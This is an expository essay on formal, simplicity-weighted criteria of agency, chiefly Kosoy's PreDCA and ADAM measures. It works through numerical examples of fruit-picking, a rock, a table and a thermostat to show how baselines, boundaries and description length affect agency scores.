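# What simplicity-weighted criteria of agency say about rocks, thermostats, idle agents and humans

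## How the criteria ascribe a goal to a system

A simplicity-weighted criterion of agency is a formula that takes a system's behaviour and returns a goal, together with a number for how strong the case is that the system pursues that goal. An earlier form of the idea is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of predicting a thing by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Dennett considers the stance legitimate wherever it helps with prediction. The formal criteria quantify how much it helps by weighing how unusually well the behaviour serves a goal against how many bits it takes to state the goal. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of intelligent agents, devised her criterion so that an AI could infer its user's values.

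### Why optimality is not enough

A goal, or utility function U, assigns a number to each possible course of events, with higher numbers for better ones. A system doesn't count as having the goal U just because its behaviour is the best possible for U, since any behaviour is the best possible for some utility function. Suppose a curtain moves in a draught over one afternoon, and let U be 1 if the curtain moves exactly as it did and 0 otherwise. The curtain then maximises U perfectly. The same construction works for every system, so you learn nothing about a system from knowing that it is optimal for some utility function. A function like this, which assigns 1 to one exact behaviour and 0 to all others, is called a degenerate utility function.

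An ordinary goal can also explain anything a system does if the observer may ascribe any beliefs to it. For example, an observer could explain all of a curtain's movements by the goal of staying in one piece, plus the belief that any other movement would lead to catastrophe. So a criterion has to restrict the beliefs it ascribes as well as the goals, or else hold the beliefs fixed.

The degenerate function only records what the curtain did, so someone who knows it has learned no more than someone who watched the curtain. The goal of winning explains more about a chess player, because it takes a line or two to state and accounts for thousands of moves. *PreDCA* (2022), an informal overview of Kosoy's proposal by the blogger carado, describes someone who concludes that "this table is really good at being the exact table it is now". The overview's remedy is to penalise complexity, so a goal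 that spells out the exact state of things is marked down for its enormous length.

### Policies, boundaries and description lengths

A policy is a rule that gives the system's action, or the odds of each action, after any history of actions and observations, including histories that never occurred. Suppose a device acts three times, with two possible actions each time, and receives one of two signals after each of the first two actions. Its policy must specify the first action, the second action after either signal, and the third after each of the four pairs of signals. That makes seven decisions, so there are 2^7 = 128 deterministic policies. An observer who watches one run sees only three of the decisions. If the system is a program, one can read the other four from its code. If it is a person, one has to guess, because watching people over time does not reveal what they would have done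 in situations that never arose. Kosoy raises this difficulty in *The learning-theoretic agenda* (2023), the long statement of her research programme.

To write down a system's policy, one must first draw a boundary around the system, which fixes its inputs and the actions it could have taken. This is easy for a chess program but not for a human. *The learning-theoretic agenda* lists some of the options for a human. The inputs and outputs might be light on the retina and muscle contractions, or electrical potentials at the surface of the brain, or at the surface of the cortex alone. It is unclear whether a person's inner monologue also counts as input and output. The choice affects the numerical results because the boundary fixes the alternatives against which one measures the system's performance.

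The description length K of a thing, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. No program can compute K for arbitrary inputs. K also depends on the programming language, although changing the language shifts every K by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. The description lengths in the small examples below are therefore assumptions, chosen to be plausible, and the results are only as reliable as those assumptions.

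The programs form a prefix-free code, which means that no program is the beginning of another. If coin tosses choose a program's bits, a given five-bit program has a 1/32 chance of coming up. Because no program begins another, one sequence of tosses can't produce two programs, so the chances of all the programs add up to at most 1. The sum of 2^(−K(U)) over all goals U is therefore also at most 1, and one can treat 2^(−K(U)) as a prior probability that favours goals with short descriptions.

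### Two baselines

How impressive a system's performance is depends on the policies it is compared with, so the criterion needs a baseline, which is a probability distribution over alternative policies. Two baselines are common. In the even baseline, every available action is equally likely at every step, so a typical policy acts randomly. In the simplicity-weighted baseline, a policy of description length K has a probability of about 2^(−K), so most of the probability goes to short programs that behave regularly.

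The even and simplicity-weighted baselines give very different probabilities even for ten two-way choices. Under the even baseline, each sequence of ten has probability 1/1024. If "alternate left and right" takes 4 bits to describe and some patternless sequence takes 12, their probabilities under the simplicity-weighted baseline are about 1/16 and 1/4096.

### The performance score and the agency score

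Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, define the quantity at the centre of the criterion. In the notation used here it is the performance score

g(U) = −log2 Pr[a policy drawn from the baseline serves U at least as well as the system's policy does].

Each additional point of g halves the probability that a random baseline policy serves U at least as well as the system does. If that probability is 1 in 1024, g is 10. If the goal is met equally well whatever the system does, every policy matches the system, so the probability is 1 and g is 0. How well a policy serves U is the expected value of U if that policy ran inside the system's boundary, given some set of beliefs about the world. Kosoy and Appel hold the beliefs fixed and recommend a simplicity prior for both the beliefs and the baseline. Their inequality points the other way because they use a loss function, for which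 lower is better. The formula in *PreDCA* is right, but the sentence explaining it gives the chance that a random policy does worse, which would give the best agents a score near zero.

The definition also allows a goal to refer to the system that has it. The quantity in "maximise my own happiness" depends on which system has the goal, unlike the quantity in "maximise Alice's happiness". Self-reference can shorten the goal's description, because the goal can refer to the boundary already drawn around the system instead of describing the person inside it.

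The performance score alone does nothing about degenerate goals, for which it is as high as it can be. So the criterion subtracts the description length of the goal. The agency score is

A = g(U) − K(U),

taken for whichever goal makes it largest. To compare rival goals for one and the same system, the criterion gives each goal a weight proportional to

2^(−K(U)) / Pr[a policy drawn from the baseline serves U at least as well].

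The weight of a goal U is 2 to the power of g(U) − K(U), so the goal with the highest score also has the greatest weight. After normalisation the weights add up to 1 for any system, even a curtain, so some goal always comes out as the most probable. Only the level of A indicates whether that goal is worth taking seriously.

The weight looks less arbitrary when read as an application of Bayes' rule. Suppose that a system with goal U is a random draw from the baseline, restricted to policies that serve U at least as well as the observed one. The chance of drawing exactly the observed policy is then its baseline probability divided by the probability in the formula. The baseline probability is the same for every U, so it cancels when goals are compared. Multiplying the remaining factor by the prior 2^(−K(U)) gives the weight. This departs from the usual use of Bayes' rule in that the observer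 sets the standard of competence after seeing the performance. It also assumes that the system meets that standard and is otherwise random, which leaves no room for a planner with characteristic faults. That assumption will matter when the criteria are applied to people.

### Alice and the red fruit

Martín Soto gives an example simple enough for a first calculation. Alice takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato, in that order, from a large basket of produce. The goal "pick an apple, then a pomegranate, then a strawberry, then a tomato" fits her choices perfectly, but the shorter goal "pick red things" also fits them, and Soto argues that it is the more natural account of what she is doing.

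His example gives no numbers, so we assume that the basket holds sixteen different items, four of them red, and that Alice takes four without putting any back. We use the even baseline. There are 16 × 15 × 14 × 13 = 43,680 ways to take four items in order, and 24 of them consist of the four red ones. A random picker therefore ends up with all the red items once in 1,820 tries on average, and g for "pick red" is log2 1820 = 10.8 bits. Only one of the 43,680 ways produces the exact sequence, so g for that goal is 15.4 bits.

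Naming one of sixteen items takes 4 bits, so specifying the exact sequence takes 16. We assume a length of 5 bits for "pick red". For comparison, we add the goal "pick fruit", also at 5 bits, and the goal of a person who does not care what she picks, at 3 bits. Eight of the sixteen items are fruit in the botanist's sense.

| Goal | g | K(U) | g − K(U) | Weight before normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
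| Pick red | 10.8 | 5 | 5.8 | 56.9 |
| This exact sequence | 15.4 | 16 | −0.6 | 0.67 |
| Pick fruit | 4.7 | 5 | −0.3 | 0.81 |
| Anything will do | 0 | 3 | −3.0 | 0.13 |

"Pick red" beats the exact sequence by about 85 to 1. The exact sequence has the higher performance score, as a degenerate goal always does, but loses that advantage because it takes longer to state. "Pick fruit" is as short as "pick red" and equally true of Alice, but it does badly because one random picker in 26 would also have picked only fruit.

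The assumed lengths could change quite a lot without changing the order. "Pick red" would have to be longer than 11.4 bits to fall behind the exact sequence. But a strange enough programming language could change the order. If a language had a one-bit command for "apple, pomegranate, strawberry, tomato", the degenerate goal would score 14.4 and rank first by a wide margin. Translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, which guarantees only that such quirks stop mattering when the quantities are large, and in a basket of sixteen items they are not.

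The verdict on the same four picks depends on what else is in the basket. If twelve of the sixteen items had been red, more than a quarter of random pickers would have taken only red ones, so g would be 1.9 and the score −3.1. A longer task can raise the score instead. With 32 items, eight of them red, and eight picks that are all red, g rises to 23.3 while the goal still takes 5 bits to describe, for a score of 18.3. The exact sequence now takes 40 bits to describe (eight items at 5 bits each) and has a g of 38.6, so its score is −1.4. A short goal's score rises with every further action that fits it because its description stays the same length, whereas a list of arbitrary actions has to grow as fast as the behaviour it lists.

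### When the degenerate goal wins anyway

That last sentence depends on the behaviour being arbitrary. Alice's sequence has no pattern except the colour, so the shortest way to write it down is to list it. Plenty of behaviour has a shorter description. Suppose a system makes a hundred two-way choices in a repeating pattern, and its policy takes 10 bits to describe. The degenerate goal "follow exactly this pattern" takes slightly more, say 12 bits. Under the even baseline the chance of matching all hundred choices is 2^(−100), so g is 100 and the score is 100 − 12 = 88. By this measure the system is far more of an agent than Alice, because of a goal that is just to do what it does.

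For the even baseline, the degenerate goal generally scores about the number of bits by which the behaviour can be compressed. Even if a mechanism takes a billion bits to describe, as long as it makes two-way choices, its score for being exactly itself will pass zero shortly after its billionth choice and then grow by one with every further choice.

The simplicity-weighted baseline removes the problem, which is the main reason for using it. A 10-bit policy has probability about 2^(−10) in that baseline, so g for the degenerate goal is about 10 however long the pattern runs, and the score is 10 − 12 = −2. Since a degenerate goal has to contain the policy, its complexity always cancels its performance to within a few bits. Kosoy makes the same observation about her later version of the measure in *The learning-theoretic agenda*.

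### How often chance produces a high score

The agency score is a maximum over all goals, so without a penalty for description length, some goal would give any behaviour a high score. The penalty is exactly large enough to make high scores unlikely by chance. A policy drawn at random from the baseline scores s or more with probability at most 2^(−s).

The proof bounds the chance of a high score for one goal, then sums over all goals. For any goal U, the chance that a random policy lands in the best fraction t of the baseline, as judged by U, is at most t (ties can only lower the chance). For U to give the policy a score of at least s, g must be at least s + K(U), so the policy must be in the best fraction 2^(−s−K(U)). The chance of that is at most 2^(−s) × 2^(−K(U)). The chance that at least one goal gives a score of s or more is at most the sum of these chances over all goals. Because the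 terms 2^(−K(U)) add up to at most 1 in a prefix-free code, the sum is at most 2^(−s).

The probability inside g works like a p-value: it is the chance that the baseline alone would produce a result at least this good. Subtracting K(U) corrects for having tested many hypotheses, with a more lenient threshold for the simple ones. In Alice's case, the chance that a random picker takes all four red items is 1 in 1,820. But an observer impressed by four red items would presumably have been just as impressed by four green items, or the four heaviest. A prefix-free code has room for at most 32 goals of 5 bits. If each had a 1 in 1,820 chance of fitting, the chance that at least one of them fits would be at most 32 in 1,820, or about 1 in 57, which is 2^(−5.8).

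So a score of 20 would arise by chance less than once in a million draws. This guarantee applies only to policies drawn from the baseline, and real systems are not drawn from the even baseline. The system with the repeating pattern scored 88 without violating the bound, because the bound rules out only that its behaviour was a run of coin tosses. A high score is evidence against the baseline, but it is evidence for agency only if the baseline includes the other ways such behaviour could arise. The simplicity-weighted baseline covers these better, since short programs are a passable stand-in for mechanisms without goals.

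### Why a simple policy cannot score high

That protection comes at a price, and the price follows from an almost trivial remark: every policy does at least as well as itself. The probability inside g therefore never falls below the baseline probability of the system's own policy. Under the simplicity-weighted baseline this is about 2^(−K(policy)), so g is at most K(policy) plus a constant, and

A ≤ K(policy) − K(U) + a constant.

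A system whose policy takes 12 bits to describe cannot score much above 12, no matter what it achieves or for how long. A system can score high only if its policy takes many more bits to describe than its goal.

The bound also holds if we replace the system's own policy with any other that does equally well, and the shortest such policy gives the tightest limit. Alice's own habits may be complicated, but the program "take a red item if there is one" would serve the goal just as well. Assume that this program takes 7 bits, two more than the goal. Then a policy that does as well as hers makes up at least 1/128 of the baseline, so g is at most 7 and her score for "pick red" is at most 2, compared with 5.8 under the even baseline. In the larger basket, where the even baseline gave her 18.3, the limit is still 2 because the short program would pick the additional red items too.

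That result is easier to accept for picking red things out of a basket, which a sorting machine could do, than for a skill such as flawless chess. The goal in chess is to win under the rules. A program that plays flawlessly needs the rules, the condition for winning and an instruction to search the whole tree of possible games to the end. The goal already includes the first two, and the search instruction is short. The search would never finish on any physical computer, but description length doesn't include running time. The shortest flawless policy is therefore only slightly longer than the goal, so the flawless player scores almost nothing. The same argument applies to any goal in a finite world that is simple to describe, since a short program can always specify an exhaustive search.

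Kosoy and Appel expect that agents with arbitrarily high finite g will exist once they extend their framework to an unlimited time horizon. Their reason is that a program could search exhaustively for a policy within some small margin of the best possible. But the bound implies that, under a simplicity-weighted baseline, g can grow without limit only if the search program also gets longer, and the only part that can get longer is the specification of the margin. High scores would then go to programs whose margins take many bits to write down, which is an odd thing to count as intelligence.

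### The version of 2023

Kosoy's later formula makes the dependence on description length explicit. In *The learning-theoretic agenda* she proposes an "algorithmic descriptive agency measure", or ADAM, which replaces the probability in g with the description length of the simplest policy that does as well:

For each pair of a goal U and beliefs M, ADAM subtracts the pair's complexity, K(U, M), from the complexity of the simplest policy that serves U at least as well as the system does, given M. The system's ADAM score is the largest such difference over all pairs.

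Unlike the earlier criterion, this one does not fix the beliefs. The observer may ascribe whatever beliefs make the system look best, but the criterion penalises the complexity of both goal and beliefs through K(U, M), the length of their joint description. This resolves the case of the curtain that fears catastrophe, because its peculiar beliefs would have to encode all its movements. The criterion also uses only the simplest good policy instead of all the good ones. Under the simplicity-weighted baseline, g can exceed the length of that policy by at most a constant, but it can be much lower if very many complicated policies also do well. Kosoy lists several similar definitions, some of which reintroduce probabilities over policies or goals, and leaves open whether they are all equivalent up to a small error.

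She gives some properties of ADAM that are easy to check. It is infinite for AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward under simplicity-weighted beliefs and that no computer could run. For every policy that a computer can run, ADAM is at most the policy's description length plus a constant, so it can be thought of as the number of bits in the description that contribute to the policy's agency. Changing the programming language alters it by at most a constant. For any number, there is a computable policy that scores at least that much. She also conjectures that most randomly generated policies have little agency by this measure. The short proof above covers the version with probabilities and does not carry over directly, since ADAM can be higher.

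The chess problem applies here too. A commenter on *The learning-theoretic agenda* argued, in a sketch he did not claim was a proof, that some very capable agents would score low because explicit optimisation algorithms are short. A computable approximation to AIXI can be described by the general algorithm, its goal and a number n that controls how good the approximation is. If n is extremely large but quick to specify, such as a value of the Ackermann function, the agent is extremely close to ideal, but its description is only a little longer than that of its goal, so its score is small. Kosoy replied that she was well aware of this. She regards the version with plain description length as a toy model and expects a realistic one to count the computation required as well, as her 2020 definition did.

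## A rock

Nobody thinks that a rock is trying to achieve anything, so a criterion of agency should give it a low score. Whether the rock's agency score A is low depends on what the observer thinks the rock could have done instead, and on the probabilities the baseline assigns to those alternatives. The rock is the same in all the calculations below.

### No alternatives

If the rock could not have done anything else, the boundary around it allows only one policy, so every draw from any baseline is that policy. Every goal U therefore has g = 0, and A = −K(U), which is always negative.

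The weights over goals reduce to the observer's simplicity prior, as they should, since watching the rock gives no evidence about its goals. But a method that only ranks goals still puts the one with the shortest description first. If "anything will do" takes 3 bits and "stay put" takes 10, the method makes the rock 2^7 = 128 times as likely to be indifferent as to want to stay where it is. The ranking also depends on the programming language used to describe the goals, so a language with a one-bit command for world conquest would make that the rock's most probable goal.

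Ranking goals and detecting agents are therefore separate tasks. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) draws the same distinction between inverse reinforcement learning, the standard technique for inferring which goal a system is optimising from how it behaves, and its own method, which measures the extent to which the system can be seen as optimising a goal at all.

Kosoy's formula works for both tasks, but detection needs a threshold on A in addition to the ranking. The lowest sensible threshold is zero, and a rock without alternatives always scores below it. An observer who examines many objects needs a higher threshold. Among a billion policies drawn from the baseline, almost a thousand could score 20 or more by chance. With a threshold of 40, the expected number of false alarms in a billion falls to about 0.001.

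The protocol in *PreDCA*, which is meant to let an AI identify its user, has a cut-off on g instead. It discards candidates whose performance score lies outside the range expected of humans. This is mainly meant to exclude superintelligent impostors, but it would also exclude a rock with a g of 0.

### A hundred chances to move

Now suppose the observer divides an afternoon into 100 steps and imagines that the rock could have moved or stayed put at each one. Under the even baseline, a random policy stays put throughout with probability 2^(−100), so g for "stay put" is 100. The goal takes 10 bits to describe, so the rock scores A = 90, compared with Alice's 18.3 for picking eight red items out of 32.

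The score mostly reflects how the observer set up the comparison. With 1,000 shorter steps, the rock would score 990. With 100 steps but four directions of movement in addition to staying, it would score about 222. A score of 90 shows only that the rock was not moving at random. "Stay put" is a degenerate goal with a short description, like the goal of following a repeating pattern, so the penalty for description length does not prevent the high score.

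The simplicity-weighted baseline brings the score down, because "never move" is about as short as a policy can be. If it takes 8 bits, it makes up at least 1/256 of the baseline. Then g is at most 8, and A for "stay put" is at most 8 − 10 = −2, whether the rock lies there for a hundred steps or a million. (The exact g is slightly lower, because longer programs such as "stay for 200 steps, then move" also match what the rock does in the first hundred.)

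One could ascribe goals other than "stay put" to a rock. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) mentions two: rolling down a hill, and convincing all observers that it is a rock. To score these goals, we assume that the field slopes, so any movement would take the rock downhill, and that any movement would make observers doubt that it is a rock.

| Goal | K(U) | A without alternatives | A, even baseline | A, simplicity-weighted baseline |
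|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything will do | 3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Stay put | 10 | −10 | 90 | about −2 |
| Convince all observers that it is a rock | 30 | −30 | 70 | about −22 |
| Roll downhill | 10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

The rock never rolls, so every policy serves "roll downhill" at least as well and g is 0. The goal of convincing observers fits the rock's behaviour just as well as "stay put" does, and ranks lower only because it is longer. A commenter on *The learning-theoretic agenda* worked out a formal case of such a tie, in which always taking the same action is optimal for two non-equivalent utility functions under certain assumptions about the prior. When several goals tie, the simplicity prior alone again determines their ranking. The threshold is still necessary with the better baseline because, in the last column, "stay put" is about twice as probable as indifference but scores below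 zero.

Two related measures give similar results. *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* defines an agent's "telos" as the complexity of its behaviour minus the complexity of the simplest utility function that corresponds to it. If the rock's utility function is "stay put", the lengths assumed here give it a telos of 8 − 10 = −2.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares explanations that include a goal with explanations that don't, and calculates the probability that a system is an agent rather than a "device", which maps inputs directly to outputs. In a simplified version of this comparison with even starting odds, the 8-bit device "never move" is favored 4 to 1 over the 10-bit goal "stay put". Both explanations predict the rock perfectly, so watching it for longer never changes those odds. The comparison correctly favors the device, but only weakly. Counting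 the agent's beliefs as well as its goal would raise those odds somewhat.

### The exact table it is now

*PreDCA* gives the example of a table that is very good at being exactly itself. Unlike the rock's goal, the table's goal is very long. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to specify the table down to the last scratch (a real table would need far more), and that every arrangement of that length is equally likely under the even baseline. The chance that a random arrangement matches the table is 2^(−1000), so g is 1,000. But the goal has to contain the same 1,000 bits plus a short instruction, say 5 bits, so K(U) is 1,005 and A = 1,000 − 1,005 = −5. A more detailed description doesn't raise A, because it adds as many bits to K(U) as to g.

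This works for a table at a single moment, but g rises to 100,000 if the observer imagines that the table could have turned into any other arrangement at each of 100 moments. The goal takes 1,010 bits, because it describes the arrangement once and adds "and keep it that way", so the table scores 98,990. Under the even baseline, the penalty for description length is therefore too small to offset g once the table has existed for a while. Under the simplicity-weighted baseline, the policy of taking this arrangement and holding it needs about 1,005 bits, so g is at most about 1,005 and the score is again at most about −5.

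A table arguably has a simple purpose, such as holding a plate a metre above the floor, and very few random arrangements of matter would do that. If one in 2^300 does, and the goal takes 40 bits to describe, the table scores 260 under the even baseline. People would ordinarily attribute this purpose to the carpenter, though, and the simplicity-weighted baseline roughly matches that judgement by giving the table a low score. A solid block a metre high would hold the plate equally well, so if the block takes 45 bits to describe, the table can't score more than about 5.

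### Who decides what the rock could have done

The laws of physics keep the rock where it is, but they also fix a chess program's next move, given its code and the position on the board. An observer who allows the program alternatives but denies them to the rock therefore needs a reason other than physical law.

The choice can affect which agents *PreDCA* counts as possible users. An agent qualifies only if it is a "precursor" of the AI, meaning that it could have prevented the AI from existing by following a different policy. Whether a rock on the desk next to the power switch meets this condition depends on whether it could have rolled onto the switch.

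*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that to tell whether a system is an agent, we have to know what it could do under other conditions as well as what it does, because outside circumstances may prevent it from acting. On this view, a brain has no less capacity for agency when the body can't carry out the actions the brain intends. A completely paralysed person moves no more than a rock does. Neither has any alternatives if we draw the system's boundary at the muscles, but the person has a great many if we draw it at the surface of the brain.

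Abel and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, hold that this kind of dependence is unavoidable. They argue that one can measure a system's agency only relative to a "reference frame", a set of commitments whose choice is arbitrary. They start from four conditions for agency, taken largely from earlier work in biology and philosophy, and argue that each depends on the frame:

- An agent has a boundary. But one can draw the boundary of a person holding a stick so that it includes the stick or leaves it out.
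- An agent is the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings seems to be, and a wall hit by a wrecking ball does not, but the verdict depends on which causal variables the observer puts in the model.
- An agent has a goal. But a reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with whatever a system does, so the observer has to add a principle, such as a preference for simplicity, to tell meaningful goals from meaningless ones.
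- An agent adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of the goal. A fixed rule that prescribes different actions in different situations is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

A rock rolling down a hill can pass all four tests if the frame is permissive enough. Its surface is the boundary, its potential energy drives the motion, reaching the bottom counts as its goal, and its path changes with the slope.

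Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. Some of its steps are also weaker than the conclusion. For the source of action, they claim only that two plausible choices of variables lead to opposite verdicts in some cases. For adaptivity, they claim that many systems allow opposite verdicts. Neither claim shows that a rock lying still in a field counts as an agent under some plausible frame.

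One can fix a criterion's programming language, baseline and threshold once for all systems, like a unit of length. Someone may still call these choices arbitrary, but nobody can then adjust them to favour a particular rock. The boundary is more troublesome, because the observer has to draw a new one around each system.

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) treats agency as relative to the observer's choice of variables and time horizons, and compares systems only when those choices match. Its definition also requires an agent's feasible actions to make some difference to what lies outside it. A rock with a single feasible action fails, because a choice with only one option carries log2 1 = 0 bits. But the observer has to specify which actions are feasible before applying the definition, so we can't use the definition to determine whether moving was feasible for the rock.

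A rival criterion, from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), depends less on the list of options. It defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that happens to be the best possible size for reducing the flow of water through a pipe. The rock isn't an agent, because it would not change its size if the pipe were wider. The rock in the field isn't an agent either, because if it were on a conveyor belt and had to move to stay in the same place, it would lie still and be carried off. This seems closer than any count of bits to the ordinary reason for denying that rocks have goals. However, Kenton and colleagues also say that whether something is a decision or a utility depends on the overall choice of variables.

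### Which programs the world is running

Kosoy tries to define the boundary so that the observer doesn't choose it. In the theory behind her criterion, an agent is a program that computes a policy, and the program's inputs and outputs form the boundary. The remaining task is to find out which programs the world is running. In the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, she told Filan that the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different.

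*PreDCA* illustrates this with a program that tests whether a number is prime. For 2^82,589,933 − 1 it returns "true". Suppose, contrary to mathematics, that it returned "false". If a computer somewhere is running the program, its screen would show something else, but if nothing in the world depends on the program, the supposition changes nothing. In intermediate cases, the two outputs lead to probability distributions over physical worlds that partly overlap, and the size of the overlap determines how probable it is that the program is running.

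Applying the test requires beliefs about how physical events relate to the outputs of programs. Kosoy recommends starting with a simplicity prior over such beliefs and narrowing it down with evidence.

The test handles contrived boundaries well. Suppose someone records the jitter of the atoms in a rock and then writes a codebook that translates it into the moves of a chess program. The rock counts as playing chess if the boundary is drawn to suit the codebook. But the rock is not running the chess program, because if the program had chosen a different move, the atoms would have jittered just as before and only the codebook would have needed to change.

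The test is less decisive about whether the rock could have moved. The program "never move" returns "stay" whatever its input. Whether the rock is running it depends on whether the rock would have moved if the program had returned "move". (The theory allows for this supposition because its hypotheses can include false outputs of programs.) On a hypothesis that derives the rock's position from gravity and friction, it would not have moved, so it is not running the program. On a hypothesis that treats the rock's movements as the program's outputs, it would have moved, so it is running the program and has two options at every step. Both hypotheses predict that the rock stays still. The simplicity prior favours the first, because gravity and friction apply to everything else and the second needs a special clause for this rock. If that clause takes 20 bits, the odds against the second hypothesis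 are about a million to one.

But a program can also compute the laws of motion, taking the forces on the rock as input and returning the rock's next position. On a hypothesis that ties the rock's motion to this computation, the program passes Kosoy's test, since if it had returned a position one metre to the left, the rock would be there. Kosoy does not object to such programs. When Filan asked how an agent in her theory could value paperclips, she replied that it would value the computations that make up a model of physics with paperclips in it. The motion program's possible outputs include movement, so the rock regains its hundred chances to move, and under the even baseline it would again score 90. The simplicity-weighted baseline keeps the score at about −2, because on a calm afternoon "never move" serves the goal of staying put as well as the laws of motion do.

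Kosoy's answer therefore limits the observer's freedom to invent a rock's options, but doesn't settle what those options are. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, what counts as a physical state may vary between hypotheses, so the choice of description that Abel and colleagues insist on remains. It is now part of the prior, which is the same for every system.

The test also can't prove that a rock contains no agent. Kosoy points out that any description of the world might be a coarse version of a finer one. One can describe the world in terms of tennis balls, bacteria, atoms or quantum fields, and each finer description may include programs that the coarser ones left out. So although an observer can become certain that a program is running, they can never rule it out.

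## A thermostat

Unlike a rock, a thermostat responds to its surroundings by switching the heater on when the room gets too cold. People readily say that it "wants" the room warmer, though few would insist on it. Orseau and colleagues report that Dennett describes the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. We would therefore expect a good criterion to place it near the border between agents and other things. Some versions do, but others count it as a strong agent if it is observed for long enough.

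### An hour of heating

Suppose a thermostat sets a heater to on or off once a minute, and consider the goal of keeping the room within half a degree of 20 °C. Draughts come and go irregularly, but in every minute exactly one of the two settings keeps the room inside that band. The goal fails if the room leaves the band even once. We assume the goal takes 25 bits to describe.

Under the even baseline, a random policy has a one in two chance of choosing the right setting each minute. It keeps the room in the band for n minutes with probability 2^(−n), so g is n, and A = n − 25. The thermostat scores −5 after 20 minutes, 35 after an hour, and 1,415 after a day. Its score reaches zero at minute 25 and a threshold of 40 at minute 65. A model that switched once a second would reach 40 in 65 seconds.

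The rising score makes sense as a measure of evidence, because an observer has much better reason after an hour than after 20 minutes to believe that something other than coin tosses controls the heater. But the thermostat is the same device throughout, so it is hard to see why it should be more of an agent at minute 60 than at minute 20.

The score also depends on the weather. On a mild evening, in three minutes out of four, the room might stay in the band whatever the heater does. Only the other 15 minutes of each hour then contribute to g, so an hour yields 15 bits and a score of −10.

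The observer's beliefs about the weather matter even more. The figures above assume an observer who knows in advance which draughts will come, so only the decisions that actually arise count. Another observer might think the room equally likely to be slightly above or slightly below 20 after each minute, but know from the wiring how the thermostat would respond either way. For this observer, a policy is certain to keep the room in the band only if it is right in every situation that might arise. There is one such situation in the first minute, two in the second, four in the third, and so on, which makes 2^n − 1 in n minutes. After five minutes g is 31 and A is 6. After 20 minutes A is over a million, compared with −5 for the same thermostat when the observer knew which draughts would come.

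### The goal and the rule

The simplicity-weighted baseline stops this growth because the thermostat's own rule is short. We assume that "read the thermometer, switch on if it shows less than 20, otherwise switch off" takes 30 bits. Every policy does at least as well as itself, so g can't exceed about 30, and A can't exceed about 30 − 25 = 5. These limits are the same whether we observe the thermostat for an hour or a century, and whether or not we know the weather, because the one rule covers every situation.

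In steady weather the limit is lower still. If the right settings alternate, a timer that switches the heater on and off keeps the room in the band without a thermometer. A program for alternating takes about 4 bits, so A for the temperature goal is at most 4 − 25 = −21. The thermometer's usefulness shows only in irregular weather.

The goal of having the heater on exactly when the thermometer shows less than 20 fits the thermostat as well as the goal of keeping the room near 20. Each minute, only one heater setting satisfies each goal, and it is the same setting for both, so both goals have the same g. The second goal, about the heater, is degenerate because it consists of the thermostat's rule plus a short instruction to value following it. We assume that it takes 32 bits.

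| Goal | K(U) | A after 20 minutes, even baseline | A after an hour, even baseline | Highest possible A, simplicity-weighted baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the room near 20 | 25 | −5 | 35 | about 5 |
| Switch on exactly when below 20 | 32 | −12 | 28 | about −2 |
| Anything will do | 3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

After 20 minutes under the even baseline, indifference is still the most probable goal, but the temperature goal overtakes it at minute 22. The odds between the first two goals stay at 2^7 = 128 to 1 however long one watches, because they come entirely from the seven-bit difference in the goals' assumed lengths. Both goals mention the same thermometer and the same number, and in a language made for heating engineers, with a short command for "switch on when below", the second might well be shorter.

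For the same reason, the exact value of 5 in the last column means little. If the rule took 24 bits instead of 30, the limit would be −1. We can safely say only that the score is close to zero.

It is also close to the score of a broken thermostat. Abel and colleagues point out that a broken thermostat whose output always sets the room to 20 can be understood as having the goal of doing so. Its policy is a constant, like the rock's. If the policy takes 10 bits and the goal 12, the limit on A is −2, so at most about seven bits separate the working thermostat from the broken one.

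Abel and colleagues add that one can draw the boundary around a thermostat in several ways. If the dial is inside the boundary, the number 20 is part of the thermostat. If the dial is outside, its setting is an input, the rule becomes "switch on when below the dial setting", and the goal becomes "keep the room near the dial setting". The rule and the goal both lose the few bits that specify 20, so neither the difference between them nor the resulting limit on A changes. The boundary does affect whether someone who turns the dial has given the thermostat a new goal or only a new input.

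*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* compares the complexity of a system's behaviour with that of the simplest goal behind it. It uses a pocket calculator as its example of a system with hardly any telos. The calculator's only plausible goal is to give the right answer to whatever someone types in, and stating that goal takes as long as describing what the calculator does. Much the same is true of a thermostat. The essay's example of the opposite extreme is an AI that maximises paperclip production. Its goal needs little more than a check for paperclips, but its behaviour is complex because it has to cope with every obstacle it might meet.

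### Charging for computation

The thermostat scores near zero under the simplicity-weighted baseline because its rule is barely longer than its goal. So does the flawless chess program from the first section, for the same reason. A criterion that doesn't distinguish the two isn't much use. Kosoy's 2020 definition is meant to separate them by penalizing computation as well as length.

She began with plain description length, but this has a problem whenever a computer can find the best policy for a goal U and beliefs M. "The best policy for U given M" is already a description of that policy, with length K(U) + K(M) plus a constant for the instruction to optimise. The policy's shortest description therefore can't be longer than that of the goal and beliefs by more than a constant, however difficult the goal is to achieve, so the difference in length can't reveal intelligence.

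The phrase is short, but carrying out the instruction may take an enormous amount of work. Kosoy therefore replaces K with a complexity measure C that has five weighted components: the length of a program that writes out a circuit, the time and the memory the program needs to do so, and the size and the memory of the circuit itself. The circuit then does the work minute by minute or move by move. For a trained system, producing the circuit corresponds to training, and running it corresponds to use. The weight of one bit of program length is fixed at 1, and the other weights are free to vary.

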